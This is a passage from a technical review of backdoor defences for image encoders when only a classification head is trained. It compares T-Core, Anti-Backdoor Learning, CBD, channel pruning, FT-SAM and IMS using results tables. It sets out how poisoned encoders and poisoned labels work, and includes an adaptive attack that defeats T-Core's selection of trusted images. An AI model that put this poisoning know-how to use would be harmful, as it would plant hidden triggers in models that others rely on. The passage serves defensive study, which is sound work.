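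The compute used to fine-tune large encoders may be a better guide to how much a repair would need. *DINOv2* (2023) gives 22,000 GPU-hours for pretraining its largest encoder and 1,000 for fine-tuning it on ImageNet, about 5% as much. A repair might need fewer images than that fine-tuning, but a more varied set of images could mean many more clusters for SSL-Cleanse to search.

Pretraining can take a lot of compute even when it needs little memory. *CanViT* (2026), which trains encoders that process an image in a series of glimpses, kept its pretraining runs under 24 GB, the capacity of a single RTX 3090. Including failed runs and early experiments, the project still used about 2,500 H100-equivalent hours before submission, or over three months of continuous use of one H100.

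Replacing a small encoder can also require a large one. Distilling DINOv2's 300-million-weight encoder from the largest version took another 8,000 GPU-hours. A defender who does the same needs a clean teacher, and training one would bring the total to 30,000 GPU-hours. *DINOv2 Meets Text* added a text encoder to an existing DINOv2 model for only 2,432 GPU-hours, but a defender can save compute this way only if they can trust the existing model.

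These single-run figures all assume that the defender already has a recipe that works. The microscope project used about 2,300 GPU-hours in total, 24 times as many as its final encoder took. Siméoni and colleagues put the whole DINOv3 project at about 9 million GPU-hours, nearly 150 times as many as training the largest model once. A defender with the published code and suitable data can avoid most of that extra compute, but one who has to use a different dataset may need several attempts.

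## What fails when only the classification head is trained

Freezing the encoder and training only a head avoids most of the computation of retraining, but it rules out most of the defences described so far. The head receives only the encoder's representations, so it can't repair a backdoor already in them. If the encoder is clean and the labelled data is poisoned, the backdoor forms in the head instead, and the usual methods of finding poisoned images stop working.

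### Heads on a poisoned encoder

Let $f$ be the frozen encoder and $c$ a head that turns a representation into one score per class. Suppose the attacker has trained the encoder to give a triggered image $\mathcal{T}(x)$ exactly the same representation as some image $x_t$ of the target class. Then

$$f(\mathcal{T}(x)) = f(x_t) \;\Rightarrow\; c\big(f(\mathcal{T}(x))\big) = c\big(f(x_t)\big) \quad \text{for every head } c.$$

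The two images will still get the same class if the developer collects more labels, checks each one by hand or chooses a different kind of head. A head that recognises the target class well makes the attack more reliable. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Regula Sub-rosa* for networks whose first layers stay frozen, and concluded that the attack succeeds about as often as the finished classifier is right.

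Real attacks only bring the two representations close together, so the argument needs a limit on how quickly the head's output can change. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. If the two representations differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the head is $L$-Lipschitz, then

$$\big\lVert c(f(\mathcal{T}(x))) - c(f(x_t)) \big\rVert \;\le\; L\,\big\lVert f(\mathcal{T}(x)) - f(x_t)\big\rVert \;\le\; L\varepsilon .$$

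*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard way to bound $L$. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and the spectral norm $\sigma(W)$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. ReLU, the usual non-linear step between layers, does not increase distances, so $L$ is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

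The gap between two class scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. If the target class leads every other class by more than this amount on $x_t$, the triggered image is also classified as the target class. For example, a three-layer head with spectral norms of 2, 1.5 and 2 has an $L$ of at most 6. If the two representations have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99, they are 0.14 apart, and the gap can change by at most 1.2. If the head gives $x_t$ a 95% probability for the target class and 4% for the runner-up, the target class leads by $\ln(0.95/0.04) = 3.17$, so the triggered image is also classified as the target class.

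A steeper head could separate the two images, but in this example $L$ would have to be at least 16. Training on clean labelled data does nothing to make the head that steep in the right place, because the data contains no triggered images.

### When the representations stay distinguishable

The argument doesn't apply if triggered images remain distinguishable from the target class. Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer heads on clean labelled data over ResNet-18 encoders poisoned by five attacks, and the results differ widely:

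| Attack on the encoder | Attack success with a head trained on clean data |
|---|---|
| BadEncoder (six combinations of datasets) | 97.6–99.6% |
| DRUPE (six combinations of datasets) | 80.5–98.1% |
| CorruptEncoder (ten-class ImageNet subset) | 58.5% |
| SSL-Backdoor (ten-class ImageNet subset) | 36.5% |
| CTRL (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and GTSRB) | 44.9%, 9.9% and 6.5% |

BadEncoder comes closest to the case where only the classification head is trained. In the data-only attacks, an ordinary head classifies many triggered images as something other than the target class, because the encoder places them outside the region that the head assigns to that class.

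A head trained on these encoders can still learn to respond to the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues also put the same trigger into the labelled data, SSL-Backdoor's success rate rose from 36% to about 87% and CorruptEncoder's from 58% to about 92%. A defender could in principle do the reverse and train the head on triggered images with correct labels. The defender would first have to recover the trigger, and the method can't work if the encoder doesn't distinguish triggered images from images of the target class.

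### Poisoned labels on a clean encoder

Zhang and colleagues also tested existing defences against poisoned downstream data. They froze a clean ResNet-18 encoder pretrained on STL-10 and trained a three-layer head on CIFAR-10. Poisoned images made up 20% of those labelled as the target class (1,250 images, or 2.5% of the dataset). They ran each detector, deleted the images it flagged, and trained a new head on the rest.

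The table gives percentages. "Found" is the share of poisoned images that the detector flagged, and "lost" is the share of clean images that it flagged by mistake.

| Detector | BadNets: found / lost | BadNets: attack success | Blended: found / lost | Blended: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.21 | – | 89.12 |
| STRIP | 6.08 / 6.18 | 87.16 | 6.00 / 5.15 | 83.01 |
| Activation clustering | 71.92 / 5.61 | 76.02 | 0.00 / 6.86 | 82.48 |
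| Spectral signatures | 49.76 / 37.19 | 59.24 | 64.48 / 36.81 | 39.21 |
| SPECTRE | 22.16 / 37.89 | 74.80 | 29.44 / 37.71 | 68.60 |
| Confusion training | 0.00 / – | 92.21 | 0.00 / – | 89.12 |
| ASSET | 32.16 / 1.23 | 64.68 | 22.88 / 1.46 | 87.10 |

Activation clustering found 71.92% of the images poisoned with BadNets, but the roughly 350 it missed were enough for the attack to succeed 76.02% of the time. It found none of the 1,250 images poisoned with Blended, yet attack success still fell from 89.12% to 82.48%. A drop of several points in this table therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a detector worked.

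SPECTRE did worse than deleting images at random, since it flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones. It had found 96% of the images poisoned by a Blended-type attack in Qi and colleagues' tests, which trained the whole network on the poisoned data. STRIP, which checks whether an image keeps its predicted class when blended with other images, did about as well as chance. Spectral signatures, which flags images that lie far out along a class's main direction of variation, gave the lowest attack success for both attacks but also removed more than a third of the clean images.

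Zhang and colleagues plotted the representations to see why. A clear boundary separated poisoned images from clean ones when they fine-tuned the whole network on the poisoned data, but it blurred or disappeared when they trained only the head. A frozen encoder can't gather the triggered images into a cluster, and the head's few layers can rearrange them only slightly.

The attack can still succeed when poisoned images don't form their own cluster, because a head may be able to separate them anyway. In an invented example, images of one class vary along two directions. Background brightness has a standard deviation of 5. The other direction has a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger shifts images by 4 along it. K-means with two clusters would mostly separate dark backgrounds from bright ones, leaving poisoned images in both groups. A head that ignored brightness and set its boundary halfway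 between the clean and poisoned averages in the second direction would separate 97.7% of the images correctly.

### Confusion training and DBD

Confusion training doesn't rely on clusters. The defender starts with some images known to be clean, gives them random wrong labels $Y^*$, and trains on them together with the suspect dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\ell\big(h(X), Y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(h(X'), Y^*\big).$$

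Here $h$ is the whole classifier, $(X, Y)$ is a batch from the suspect dataset and $X'$ is a batch of the clean images. The random labels conflict with what the model learns about ordinary images, so the model should lose the ability to classify them. It should keep the link between the trigger and the target class, because none of the clean images carries the trigger. The images it still fits after this training should therefore be the poisoned ones.

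With 1,000 clean images, confusion training found no poisoned images in either attack. The random labels can thoroughly disrupt ordinary classification only if training can change enough of the network, and a head has too few adjustable weights. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 40% of images with the lowest loss after confusion training and found many clean ones among them. ASSET uses a related idea, but it trains an additional full network, which a user who can train only a head can't do.

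DBD, as Huang and colleagues designed it, can't run when the encoder is frozen, because its first stage trains the encoder by self-supervised learning and its last stage updates every weight. A user could skip both stages and keep only the loss-based filter, but the filter relies on an encoder that has already trained on the poisoned images, as it had in DBD's own frozen-encoder test. Zhang and colleagues rule out two other defences because both look for neurons whose behaviour becomes more linear during training, and the neurons of a frozen encoder don't change.

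### Anti-Backdoor Learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) start from the premise that a model learns poisoned images faster than clean ones. For each of nine attacks, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. The average loss always fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

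Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) uses this difference in two stages. For the first 20 passes, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{early}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell\,\big], \qquad \gamma = 0.5,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one image. When an image's loss falls below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images stay near the threshold, while the model learns the poisoned ones so quickly that their losses escape below it. ABL then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the second stage it lowers the loss on the remaining images and raises it on the isolated ones, so that the model unlearns the trigger.

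ABL works well when the whole network can be trained. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, it cut the success rate of the BadNets attack from 100% to 0.03% and lowered clean accuracy by only about one percentage point. It was less effective against the Blended attack, which still succeeded about 25% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues measured the same losses with a frozen encoder and found no consistent difference in how fast the head learned poisoned and clean images. On a clean encoder, the head learned BadNets and clean images at a similar pace, and it learned clean images faster than Blended ones. When both the encoder and the labelled data carried the trigger, the head learned poisoned images faster only during the first few passes. A likely reason is that a pretrained encoder already places images of the same class close together, which makes the intended task easy from the start.

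They then ran ABL on GTSRB with a ResNet-18 encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and varied the share of images it isolated. In the Blended columns, the encoder is clean and the labelled data contains 562 poisoned images. In the BadEncoder columns, both the encoder and the data carry the trigger, and 525 images are poisoned. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent.

| Share isolated | Blended: poisoned images isolated | Blended: result | BadEncoder: poisoned images isolated | BadEncoder: result |
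|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 77.57 / 83.14 | – | 78.10 / 99.97 |
| 1% | 0 | 46.63 / 49.83 | 0 | 44.74 / 98.29 |
| 5% | 0 | 39.03 / 57.69 | 401 | 42.05 / 97.96 |
| 10% | 0 | 25.66 / 66.45 | 519 | 30.14 / 95.86 |
| 15% | 0 | 16.48 / 30.40 | 520 | 17.51 / 0.00 |
| 20% | 122 | 10.37 / 38.70 | 520 | 13.62 / 0.03 |

With Blended, ABL isolated 15% of the images and caught none of the poisoned ones, while a random 15% would have caught about 84. The poisoned images must therefore have had unusually high losses rather than low ones. ABL's second stage then unlearned clean images, which explains the collapse in accuracy. With BadNets, isolating 1% of the images also caught no poisoned ones and cut clean accuracy from 78% to 47%.

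ABL failed differently against BadEncoder. When it isolated 10% of the images, it caught 519 of the 525 poisoned ones, but the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. This is expected when the encoder is frozen. Clean images of the target class, most of which probably stayed in the trusted set, have nearly the same representations as the triggered images, so every step that trains the head to recognise the clean ones also restores the backdoor. Attack success reached zero only when clean accuracy had fallen to 18%, presumably because the head no longer recognised the target class.

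### Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, rely on the same premise but don't try to isolate poisoned images. Their method, Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), first trains a model $f_B$ on the poisoned data for about five passes, long enough to learn the backdoor but not the intended task. It then freezes $f_B$ and trains a second model, $f_C$, to classify images while sharing as little information as possible with $f_B$'s representations. A small additional network estimates how much the two models share. Each image also gets a weight,

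$$w(x) = \frac{\ell(f_B(x), y)}{\ell(f_B(x), y) + \ell(f_C(x), y)} .$$

If a poisoned image has a loss of 0.01 under $f_B$ and 2 under $f_C$, its weight is 0.005, so it hardly affects $f_C$. A clean image with losses of 1.5 and 1 has a weight of 0.6. When both models could train in full, CBD reduced attack success to about 1% on average across six attacks, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

When only the head could be trained, training the first model for longer lowered clean accuracy and, in most cases, attack success. The results are again for GTSRB and show clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent. The last three columns differ in how many passes the first model made through the data.

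| Attack | No defence | 1 pass | 7 passes | 9 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79.2 / 96.4 | 75.1 / 93.8 | 63.2 / 78.6 | 61.5 / 77.5 |
| Blended | 77.1 / 92.1 | 74.6 / 89.8 | 57.5 / 88.6 | 51.9 / 54.9 |
| BadEncoder | 79.4 / 99.7 | 75.8 / 99.5 | 54.0 / 0.2 | 53.4 / 0.8 |
| DRUPE | 74.7 / 99.3 | 45.6 / 97.0 | 39.5 / 93.3 | 38.8 / 92.8 |

The study of head-only training attributes this to entanglement. If the first model has learned harmless features along with the backdoor, forcing the second model away from the first removes both. CBD stopped BadEncoder after seven passes, but by then clean accuracy had dropped by 25 points.

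### Repairing a head with clean images

Existing methods for repairing a poisoned head also failed when given clean labelled images. Zhang and colleagues tried FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect, and I-BAU, which searches for possible triggers and trains the model to resist them. With clean images equal to a tenth of GTSRB, FT-SAM lowered clean accuracy from about 80% to between 19% and 23% across seven attacks. I-BAU, with three tenths, left it between 13% and 18%. Some attacks still worked, including SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern and succeeded 52% of the time after FT-SAM.

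The T-Core paper presents the failure of FT-SAM and I-BAU as further evidence that clean and poisoned features are hard to separate inside a head. However, the encoder in this test was clean, so a new head trained only on clean images would have no backdoor to remove. T-Core itself kept about 78% accuracy when it started from the same tenth of the images and updated only the head. The failure therefore reflects those two procedures, or their settings, more than what a head can learn. A user with enough trusted labels and a trusted encoder should discard a suspect head and train another.

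### Pruning sensitive channels

Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP) needs no images and computes no gradients, so it would suit a user with little memory. Zheng, Tang and colleagues reason that a small trigger can change a model's prediction only if some channels respond strongly to small changes in the input. They bound the sensitivity of channel $k$ in layer $l$ by

$$\lVert F_k^{(l)} \rVert_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \lVert w_k^{(l)} \rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big),$$

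where $F_k^{(l)}$ maps the input image to that channel's output and $w_k^{(l)}$ contains the channel's own weights. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so CLP has to compare only the first factor. It removes channels whose value exceeds the layer's mean by more than $u$ standard deviations. With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 and $u = 3$, it would remove every channel above 1.6.

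To test the premise, Zheng's group used a known trigger to measure how much each channel's output actually changed:

$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\mathcal{T}(x))\big\rVert_2 .$$

In a ResNet-18 that had learned the BadNets backdoor through ordinary supervised training, channels with a high bound tended to have a high trigger-activated change (TAC).

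Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison for the last four convolutional layers of an encoder poisoned by DRUPE. The bound no longer reliably identified the channels that responded to the trigger, and they concluded that the backdoor was spread over more channels. The bound only limits how much a channel can change in the worst case. An attacker who trains the encoder directly can use many moderately sensitive channels instead of a few extreme ones.

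They also tried every value of $u$ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. They pruned the encoder, the head or both, depending on where they had put the poison, which a real defender would not know. No setting gave both low attack success and high clean accuracy, as attack success and clean accuracy fell almost together. The premise may still hold for some poisoned encoders, since pruning sensitive channels weakened CTRL in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

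### An attack that relies on frozen layers

Developers usually follow the publisher's advice about which layers to freeze, so an attacker who publishes a model can choose where to put the backdoor. Yao and colleagues built such an attack, Latent Backdoor, on networks pretrained with labels. It makes triggered images match the target class at a layer that the developer will leave frozen. The published model needn't have the target class among its outputs. The backdoor becomes active when a developer trains new final layers for a task that includes that class.

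With the recommended layers frozen, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on traffic signs, faces and irises. Jin and colleagues say its success rate falls from 99% to 0% when the developer fine-tunes all the layers. In Yao and colleagues' own test, fine-tuning only some of the layers was enough. On a 16-layer face recognition network with the backdoor at layer 14, success dropped from 100% to 0% as soon as training included any layer before the fourteenth.

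Jin and colleagues got a similar result with newer encoders. After they fine-tuned a whole CLIP encoder to classify satellite images into 45 classes, Latent Backdoor succeeded about 2% of the time, the rate expected by chance. But fine-tuning every layer doesn't stop every attack. Jin and colleagues' own attack still moved 87% of images from other classes into the target class after they fully fine-tuned a ResNet-50 encoder. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, fine-tuning all the layers of a network that had learned the BadNets backdoor left attack success at 99%, even after the defender discarded the 20% of training images that looked most suspicious. Fine-tuning only the last layers reduced it to 22%, perhaps because that backdoor depended more on the link between features and labels.

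In Yao and colleagues' test, training more layers on the same small dataset lowered clean accuracy because the network began to overfit. They suggest that a developer simulate the attack on the downloaded model, find the earliest layer where it works, and fine-tune from that layer onward. In their experiments, that layer was always the last convolutional layer or one of the fully connected layers after it. Earlier layers output so many values that the attacker's optimisation usually failed. An attacker with more data and computing power might succeed there, which would force the developer to retrain much more of the network.

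## Repairing a small part of the encoder

Fine-tuning from the backdoor's layer onward works only if the defender can find that layer, and may require retraining much of the network. T-Core, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Secure Transfer Learning*, instead looks for suspicious channels throughout the encoder and replaces about a tenth of them. It is meant for a user who trusts neither the encoder nor the labelled data and has no other images.

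T-Core needs labels for the user's task, so somebody who has only unlabelled images can't use it. Its clustering step is unsupervised, but it runs within each labelled class, and all the later steps train on labels.

### Choosing images to trust

T-Core begins by training an ordinary head on the suspect data with the encoder frozen. For every image, it then records the encoder's representation and the outputs of the head's first two layers. It works through each labelled class separately:

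1. DBSCAN groups the class's images at each of the three layers. T-Core keeps only the images that fall in the largest group at all three.
2. For each remaining image $x$ in class $k$, T-Core finds the 50 nearest neighbours $N^l(x)$ at each layer $l$. It counts the neighbours that appear at every layer and carry the same label:

$$n(x) = \left|N^1(x) \cap N^2(x) \cap N^3(x) \cap D_k\right|,$$

where $D_k$ is the set of images with label $k$.

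3. The 1% of the class with the highest counts become the first trusted images.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on five datasets, with poisoned images making up 10% to 30% of the target class. In 212 of 225 tests, T-Core selected no poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the target class poisoned, it selected 62 images from that class. A random selection of the same size would include about 12 poisoned images.

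The largest group is a safe choice only if clean images outnumber poisoned ones in the class, which may not be true for rare classes. The smallest class in GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, has 210 images, so if an attacker added 250 mislabelled ones, they would outnumber the clean images.

A trusted set this small can't support the later stages, so T-Core enlarges it with confusion training, giving the trusted images the random wrong labels. With a frozen encoder, the images that the head still fits well are no guide to the poison, but the other end of the ranking is much more useful. The head still partly links the trigger to its label, so the images with the highest loss are nearly all clean. T-Core moves the worst-fitting 5% of the remaining images into the trusted set, resets the head and repeats until the set holds 10% of the data. (Some of the experiments use 20%.)

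On CIFAR-10, at most two of the 5,000 images chosen this way were poisoned in each of seven attacks. When Zhang and colleagues expanded the set to 25,000 images, as many as 387 were poisoned. They describe contamination at that size as below 1%, but their counts reach 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 3.3% on STL-10.

### Choosing channels to replace

T-Core next uses the trusted images to decide which of the encoder's channels to keep. It relies on the normalisation layers, which rescale each channel's output $z$ to

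$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the channel's outputs, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trainable weights. A standard ResNet-18 has 9,600 of these trainable weights out of about 11 million. The procedure damages the encoder and then partly restores it:

1. **Damage.** T-Core changes only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and it changes them to raise the classification loss on the whole suspect dataset. It stops when training accuracy falls below 20%.
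2. **Restore.** It freezes the damaged encoder and gives every channel a mask value between 0 and 1, starting at 1. It then trains only the masks, for 120 passes, to bring back accuracy on the trusted images.
3. **Filter.** In each layer, the 10% of channels with the lowest mask values count as untrusted. T-Core throws away the damaged normalisation weights and goes back to the original encoder.

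With $f$ for the original encoder, $\hat f$ for the damaged one, $c$ for the head, $\ell$ for the classification loss and $m \odot \hat f$ for the damaged encoder with its channels masked, the two training steps are

$$\max_{\gamma,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\,\ell\big(c(f(x)),y\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{trusted}}}\,\ell\big(c((m\odot \hat f)(x)),y\big).$$

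The masks and the normalisation weights each amount to less than 1% of the encoder. But they are in every layer, so training them still requires a backward pass through the whole network.

The filter relies on channels useful for the clean task keeping high mask values while channels that serve the backdoor lose them. It isn't obvious that this should work, because a channel that stays silent on clean images has little effect on the loss. Training may leave its mask near 1, and T-Core would then treat it as trusted. The damage step may help by making such channels interfere with clean images, but the support for the filter is mostly experimental.

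### Retraining and enlarging the pool

T-Core now gives the untrusted channels and the head new random weights and trains both on the trusted images. The other 90% of the channels stay frozen. As the model improves, T-Core adds more images to the training pool:

- For ten rounds, it adds the 2% of remaining images in each class that have the lowest loss.
- For another ten rounds, it adds the 2% with the lowest loss regardless of class, which lets more images come from classes that the attacker didn't target.
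- After that, it trains a temporary copy of the model for one pass on the images still outside the pool, and adds the 5% whose loss falls least. Poisoned images should be easy to learn, so their loss should fall a lot.

It stops when the pool contains 90% of the dataset. The last rule assumes that poisoned images are easy to learn, an assumption that failed for Anti-Backdoor Learning with a frozen encoder. Zhang and colleagues argue that a few hard-to-learn poisoned images would do little harm if they entered the pool. T-Core also trains some of the encoder's channels, which may restore some of the difference in learning speed between poisoned and clean images.

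Still, the stopping point matters a great deal. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack:

| Final size of the pool | Poisoned images in it | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 80.6% | 2.3% |
| 85% | 5 | 82.3% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 13 | 87.4% | 5.9% |
| 95% | 88 | 86.6% | 79.4% |
| 97% | 568 | 85.5% | 71.5% |

Expanding the pool from 90% to 95% of the dataset let in 75 more poisoned images and restored the backdoor. With the SIG attack, which overlays a faint wave pattern, attack success was still only 3.1% at 95%. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning the stopping point to the kind of poisoning, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success. If an attacker has poisoned more than a tenth of the dataset, a 90% pool must contain some poisoned images.

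### Comparison with distillation

Zhang and colleagues tested the channel filter separately on poisoned encoders, using clean labelled data, and compared it with the distillation defence by Han, Huang and colleagues. Distillation used either clean pretraining images or images from the later task. After applying T-Core's filter, Zhang and colleagues trained either a new head alone or a new head and the untrusted channels. The encoders poisoned by BadEncoder and DRUPE were pretrained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent.

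| Attack and later task | No defence | Distilled, pretraining images | Distilled, task images | Filtered, new head only | Filtered, untrusted channels also trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, STL-10 | 76.6 / 98.5 | 64.4 / 6.2 | 54.5 / 3.5 | 64.5 / 0.0 | 76.3 / 0.9 |
| BadEncoder, GTSRB | 80.8 / 99.6 | 68.1 / 1.5 | 69.3 / 1.6 | 63.7 / 1.1 | 90.1 / 0.4 |
| BadEncoder, SVHN | 65.4 / 97.6 | 66.7 / 10.4 | 71.8 / 32.3 | 64.6 / 3.5 | 92.2 / 2.8 |
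| DRUPE, SVHN | 73.0 / 92.7 | 65.7 / 57.7 | 72.8 / 50.1 | 74.1 / 5.2 | 92.2 / 2.8 |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 75.3 / 44.9 | – | 62.4 / 1.7 | 50.8 / 2.5 | 62.4 / 0.7 |
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-10 | 82.9 / 36.5 | – | 70.5 / 3.1 | 65.9 / 2.9 | 85.8 / 2.7 |

With only a new head, the filter preserves accuracy no better than distillation, and it does 4 to 6 points worse on traffic signs and 12 points worse against the CTRL attack. Its clearest advantage is on SVHN, the house-number dataset, where much of the backdoor survives distillation.

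Retraining the untrusted channels brings the large gains in accuracy, but it also makes the comparison uneven, because the undefended classifier and the distilled encoders get only a new head. Removing a backdoor can't explain a rise from 81% to 90% on clean traffic signs, so part of the gain must come from training more weights on the task. A fairer test would reset and retrain a random tenth of the channels in the same encoder. This would also show whether the masks find the backdoor or whether replacing any tenth would be enough. The two SVHN results in the last column match to two decimal places in the paper (92.20 and 2.82), which suggests a copying error in one of them.

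### Results for the whole procedure

The complete procedure has to find its own trusted images, and accuracy suffers for it. These are the results with poisoned encoders and clean labelled data:

| Attack and later task | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, STL-10 | 76.58 → 55.23 | 98.51 → 4.29 |
| BadEncoder, GTSRB | 80.77 → 90.86 | 99.63 → 3.90 |
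| BadEncoder, SVHN | 65.35 → 85.93 | 97.56 → 3.76 |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 75.31 → 56.66 | 44.90 → 3.07 |
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-10 | 82.85 → 72.35 | 36.48 → 0.42 |
| CorruptEncoder, ImageNet-10 | 82.35 → 72.82 | 58.46 → 1.03 |

T-Core removed the backdoor every time, but on STL-10 the classifier lost 21 points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the small dataset, which has only 5,000 labelled images, and to T-Core stopping at 4,500 of them. Missing the last 500 images seems too small a change to explain such a large drop, and in the CTRL test on CIFAR-10, which had 50,000 images, the classifier still lost 19 points. The pool may be short of difficult clean images, since T-Core mostly adds images that its model already fits.

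With poisoned encoders, accuracy rose on traffic signs and digits in every test and fell on photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects. Signs and digits are probably easy to learn from labels once part of the encoder can change. For photographs, the reset channels may have held features that the labelled data couldn't replace.

When only the labelled data was poisoned, the accuracy losses were smaller. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, T-Core cut BadNets' attack success from 92.9% to 3.9%, and accuracy fell from 85% to 80%. T-Core also worked against two independent attackers. In one traffic-sign test, it cut the attack success of a BadEncoder backdoor in the encoder from 99.1% to 1.1%, and that of an Adap-Blend backdoor in the data from 54.5% to 5.1%. In the worst results of this kind, attack success was a little above 10%, which is still a large improvement.

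Zhang and colleagues also adapted T-Core to vision transformers, the type of network used in DINOv3 and most recent encoders. Transformers have no convolutional channels, so they treated each output of a linear layer as a channel. A layer with 1,536 by 512 weights, for example, has 1,536 channels. Across seven tests, attack success started between 63% and 100% and fell to at most 5.6%, while accuracy fell by at most 4 points. These results are encouraging, but the transformers tested were small by current standards.

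### An attacker who knows about T-Core

T-Core depends on its first trusted images being clean, so Zhang and colleagues built an attack on that step. The attacker has the user's encoder and dataset, runs T-Core's selection on the clean data, and gets a set $S_t$ of typical images from the target class. The attacker then searches for one small change $\delta$ that makes any image look like them at all the layers T-Core checks:

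$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|D|\,L}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big\lVert h^l(x+\delta) - \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{x'\in S_t} h^l(x')\Big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $h^l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $L$ is the number of layers checked. The attacker limits how much $\delta$ can change any pixel's value on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Largest change to a pixel | Attack success without a defence | With T-Core | Poisoned images among the first trusted ones |
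|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.7% | 5.7% | 0 |
| 8 | 96.1% | 13.4% | 1 |
| 12 | 96.5% | 21.5% | 4 |
| 16 | 96.8% | 92.5% | 38 |

At the largest setting, more than half of the target-class images that T-Core selected as trusted were probably poisoned, and the defence failed. Zhang and colleagues consider a budget of 16 large, but it is about 6% of the brightness range, which many people wouldn't notice, and BadNets changes some pixels completely.

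Some of this attack success may not come from a backdoor. A pattern that makes images resemble the target class inside the encoder could also fool a clean classifier, and filtering would not fix that. On the other hand, the attack targets only the choice of trusted images. An attacker who also designed the trigger to share channels with the clean task might succeed with a smaller change.

T-Core's dependence on trusted images is also a problem without any special attack. STL-10 has 500 clean images per class, so T-Core starts from about five per class. People often download an encoder because they have few labels, and T-Core works worst for them.

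### FT-SAM, I-BAU and pruning masks

A user who already has some trusted labelled images can skip T-Core's selection and go straight to repair. Two standard ways to do this are FT-SAM, which guards against the worst small change $\epsilon$ to the weights $w$, and I-BAU, which guards against the worst small change $\delta$ to the images:

$$\text{FT-SAM:}\ \min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} \mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon) \qquad\qquad \text{I-BAU:}\ \min_w \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(h_w(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

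$\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on the trusted images, $h_w$ is the classifier, and $\rho$ and $r$ limit the two changes.

FT-SAM and I-BAU both greatly reduce accuracy when applied to a head on a frozen encoder, and Zhang and colleagues found that more clean data barely helped. With a clean set half the size of GTSRB, accuracy against the Blended attack was 28% for FT-SAM and 16% for I-BAU. T-Core's retraining stage, limited to the head, reached 81% and cut attack success to 0.1%.

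FT-SAM does much better when it can change the whole network. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) tests it on classifiers trained with labels, in 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. With 100 clean images per class, the median loss of accuracy was zero and the median attack success rate was 3.3%. So FT-SAM's failure on a frozen encoder comes from that setting, or from how Zhang and colleagues tuned FT-SAM, not from its basic idea.

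Dunnett and colleagues' own method, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), only switches channels off. Ordinary pruning learns one mask that removes the backdoor. IMS also learns an inverse mask that should remove the clean task and keep the backdoor. Each channel has two learned numbers, $a$ and $s$, both between 0 and 1. Apart from some smoothing, they work like this:

| | Value in the mask | Value in the inverse mask |
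|---|---|---|
| $a > 0.5$ | 1 | $s$ |
| $a < 0.5$ | $s$ | 1 |

Both versions of the network keep the channel if $s$ is 1, and exactly one keeps it if $s$ is 0. Most channels serve both tasks, so without shared channels the method would have to split the network into two halves that each still worked.

IMS looks for likely triggers using the inverse mask, which removes the clean channels. For each clean image, it searches for a change that makes the original model and the inverse-masked model give the same wrong answer. Such a change probably works through the backdoor. IMS then adjusts the masks so that the repaired model classifies the altered images correctly.

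The table gives medians over the 288 cases, multiplied by 100. The last column measures how far the repaired model falls short of classifying triggered images correctly. Lower is better in all three columns.

| Clean images per class | Method | Loss of clean accuracy | Attack success | Shortfall on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | IMS | 17.3 | 5.6 | 38.9 |
| 2 | FT-SAM | 19.0 | 4.6 | 55.3 |
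| 10 | IMS | 9.8 | 4.7 | 28.5 |
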